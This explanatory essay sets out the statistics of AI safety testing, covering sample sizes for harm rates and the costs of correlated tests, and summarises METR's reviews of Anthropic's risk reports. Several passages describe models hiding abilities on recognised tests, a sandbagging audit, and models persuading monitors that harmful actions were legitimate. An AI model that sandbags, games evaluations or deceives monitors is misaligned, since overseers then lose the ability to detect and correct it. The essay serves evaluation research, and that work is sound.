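The harm rate matters far more than the starting belief across this range. When harm is rare, even an unacceptable model will usually behave well, so each clean prompt is weak evidence. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, enough for any entry in the first row and none in the others. But a developer who began 99% sure that the model was acceptable would need only two clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, because at a cost ratio of 100 they were nearly ready to release it untested. Developers should therefore have to justify their prior odds as carefully as their test results.

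These numbers are useful for interpreting a clean result, but they would make a poor pass rule. A model with the acceptable rate of 1 in 200 would get through 915 prompts without a failure only about 1% of the time, so a team that required a clean result would reject nearly every acceptable model. It would do better to run more prompts and allow some failures. With 5,000 prompts, up to 29 confirmed failures would still satisfy the formula at a cost ratio of 100 and even odds. About 82% of acceptable models would meet that limit, compared with about 0.1% of unacceptable ones. Requiring a clean result makes sense only if an acceptable model should almost never do harm. If its rate is practically zero, 459 clean prompts are enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 to the same standard.

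Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure on a test of 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench suite. If an unacceptable model does harm on 1 prompt in 100, a clean result divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by about 14. One failure still divides them by about 7, because an unacceptable model would fail five prompts on average. If an unacceptable model does harm on only 1 prompt in 1,000, a clean result divides the odds by just 1.3, and one failure multiplies them by 1.5. Such a model has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts.

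The comparison is different when testers want to know whether the model can do something at all, such as give working instructions for a weapon. A single reproducible failure almost proves that it can, but a clean result is very weak evidence that it can't, because a capable model could easily produce one.

### What counts as a trial

Kaur's sample sizes assume that the trials are approximately independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others too. A standard adjustment, which Kaur describes as an approximation, divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the team would need about 3,100 prompts to match the evidence from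 915 independent ones.

A model's failure rate depends on whether we count prompts or responses. Anthropic tested Claude 2, a model from 2023, on 328 harmful prompts and sampled five responses to each. According to the model card, Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of the prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. The rate per response matters more for deployment, because users receive responses. That rate is unknown, since the model card doesn't give the number of bad responses among the 1,640.

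The calculation also assumes a fixed scoring rule, because the rule determines what counts toward the harm rate. If the team counts only lies that its evaluators catch and then confirm, a model that lies in 1% of its reports has a measured rate of 0.78%, and the team would need 1,174 clean reports instead of 915. If evaluators became more lenient during the test, the measured rate would fall even though the model hadn't changed. Kaur recommends that, before a test begins, developers publish the harms they are looking for, the rates they want to detect and their decision rules.

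Even a large, independent sample shows only how a model behaves on the kind of prompts it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. The suites imitate attacks, so they naturally differ from ordinary use, and they may still resemble real attacks. But a developer can't use a clean result to estimate the harm rate in deployment without some reason to think the model behaves similarly in both settings.

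Skilled testers can get strong evidence from far fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, a team of experts finds the problem in 90% of unacceptable models and raises a false alarm on 10% of acceptable ones. Each search that finds nothing divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine, so three independent searches that find nothing divide them by more than 100. If the experts raised a false alarm on 85% of acceptable models, a search that found nothing would divide the odds by only 1.5. A search counts as one trial even if it includes hundreds of prompts, because the experts choose each prompt in response to earlier answers.

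These rates are hard to measure. The team would need many more models than the five in the sandbagging audit, some known to have the problem and others known not to. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed on them. A model that recognizes a test and hides its problem would also be harder to catch than the reference models.

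### How many tests a model must pass

Developers usually run several tests before they release a model. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how many of those tests a model should have to pass. It treats the tests as imperfect measures of one property, such as honesty, and looks for a rule that achieves a chosen reliability, meaning the share of passing models that are actually acceptable.

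In the main configuration, a developer has 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 acceptable ones, perhaps different versions saved during training. An unacceptable model passes each test 30% of the time and an acceptable one 95% of the time. To reach 99% reliability, the rule must pass unacceptable models at no more than about one ten-thousandth of the rate at which it passes acceptable ones. If the tests make independent errors and a model must pass all of them, each test multiplies the ratio of these two rates by 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Eight tests are enough, and 0.95⁸, or 66%, of acceptable models pass all eight.

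Tests of the same property tend to share errors, since a flaw that one test misses will often escape similar tests. Pollanen represents this with a hidden score for each model that affects its results on every test. When the correlation between test scores rises, the number of tests needed for 99% reliability increases sharply:

| Correlation between tests | Tests needed if a model must pass them all | Acceptable models that pass |
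|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | Just under 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, an unacceptable model that has passed many tests probably has a flaw that tests rarely detect, so another pass is little evidence that the model is acceptable. Each new test also gives an acceptable model another chance to fail. Pollanen proves that, under these assumptions, adding tests and requiring a pass on every one can achieve any reliability below 100%, but the share of acceptable models that pass falls toward zero.

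Requiring a model to pass every test can be the wrong rule even when it gives the most reliable result. With 20 independent tests, requiring 20 passes would keep only 36% of acceptable models. Requiring 15 would keep nearly all of them and still achieve 99.6% reliability. A developer that looks only at reliability will never choose 15, because each additional required pass raises reliability slightly. Pollanen recommends setting a reliability target and choosing the most lenient rule that meets it.

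Sometimes no lenient rule is reliable enough. At a correlation of 0.3, requiring a model to pass all 20 tests achieves only 86% reliability. With 80 tests, the developer can reach 99% only by requiring the model to pass every one, which rejects 72% of acceptable models. A developer also shouldn't use a rule like "15 of 20" for requirements that are all essential. If a model has to be honest and also refuse to help build weapons, a good result on one can't compensate for failing the other.

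Developers may not know how correlated their tests are, and underestimating the correlation can lead them to release more unacceptable models. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 versions of a model, 10 of them acceptable, and requires each to pass 12 tests. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, reliability is 94%, and the team can expect to release 0.4 unacceptable versions on average. If the correlation is really 0.4, reliability falls to 62% and the average rises to 4.3. The team can't learn the correlation from a table of public test scores, because good models tend to do well on every test. It has to measure the correlation separately among models it knows are acceptable and among models it knows are unacceptable.

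Pollanen calculated all of these figures from a mathematical model rather than measuring them on real release tests. The calculations assume that every test has the same error rates and that a single hidden factor explains the shared errors. They also depend heavily on the starting odds of 100 to 1 against a model being acceptable, which may suit a large collection of training versions but not one nearly finished product. With even starting odds, four independent tests would achieve 99% reliability and keep 81% of acceptable models.

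Pollanen also describes a way to certify a rule from data without assuming this statistical model, but it needs very large samples. In one example with the original odds and a shortlist of 20 rules, the developer would need to test about 221,000 models known to be unacceptable and have none pass. Nobody has that many known cases of hidden deception. Developers can more realistically combine tests that fail for different reasons, such as log checks and training methods that expose hidden abilities.

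### When the verdict is sounder than the evidence

Developers combine test results with arguments about what a model could do and which safeguards would stop it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Two of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern safeguards.

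Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but thought the report was inadequate to rule out misalignment. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) summarizes their reasons in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that the report's methods would have reliably detected a high risk.

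Both judgments can be correct because catastrophic risk depends on both whether a model is misaligned and whether a misaligned model could do catastrophic damage. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and an assessment that would catch only half of misaligned models finds nothing. The chance of misalignment falls to 11%, which is still too high to rule it out. But if a misaligned model of that ability had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 1 in 9,000. If a more capable model had a 1 in 10 chance, the same clean assessment would leave a risk of about 1 in 90. A developer whose verdict relies on a model's limited ability therefore can't apply that verdict to a more capable model.

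Several of the reviewers' criticisms concern what the tests measured. Anthropic used a benchmark of covert capabilities to judge whether models could evade its internal monitoring. According to 春夏冬, the reviewers considered the benchmark a poor substitute for a direct test, partly because it missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models later used such tactics in real incidents. Some incidents also matched a kind of misalignment that the report had argued was unlikely, which weakened the argument for dismissing similar cases. The reviewers recommended having people test the whole monitoring system by trying to get past it.

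The claims in Anthropic's report may also fail together, like Pollanen's correlated tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. A model that recognized both an alignment test and a capability test could behave well on the first and hide its abilities on the second. A reader who treated the two reassuring results as independent would then be too confident.

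Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The internal version included examples of worrying behaviour and of how the monitors responded, which led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

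METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the evidence came from a survey of the model's users, which METR criticized for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic's summary had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any major field.

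The verdict also depends on which threshold a reviewer applies. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger, so a model can cross that threshold and still be safe to use for now.
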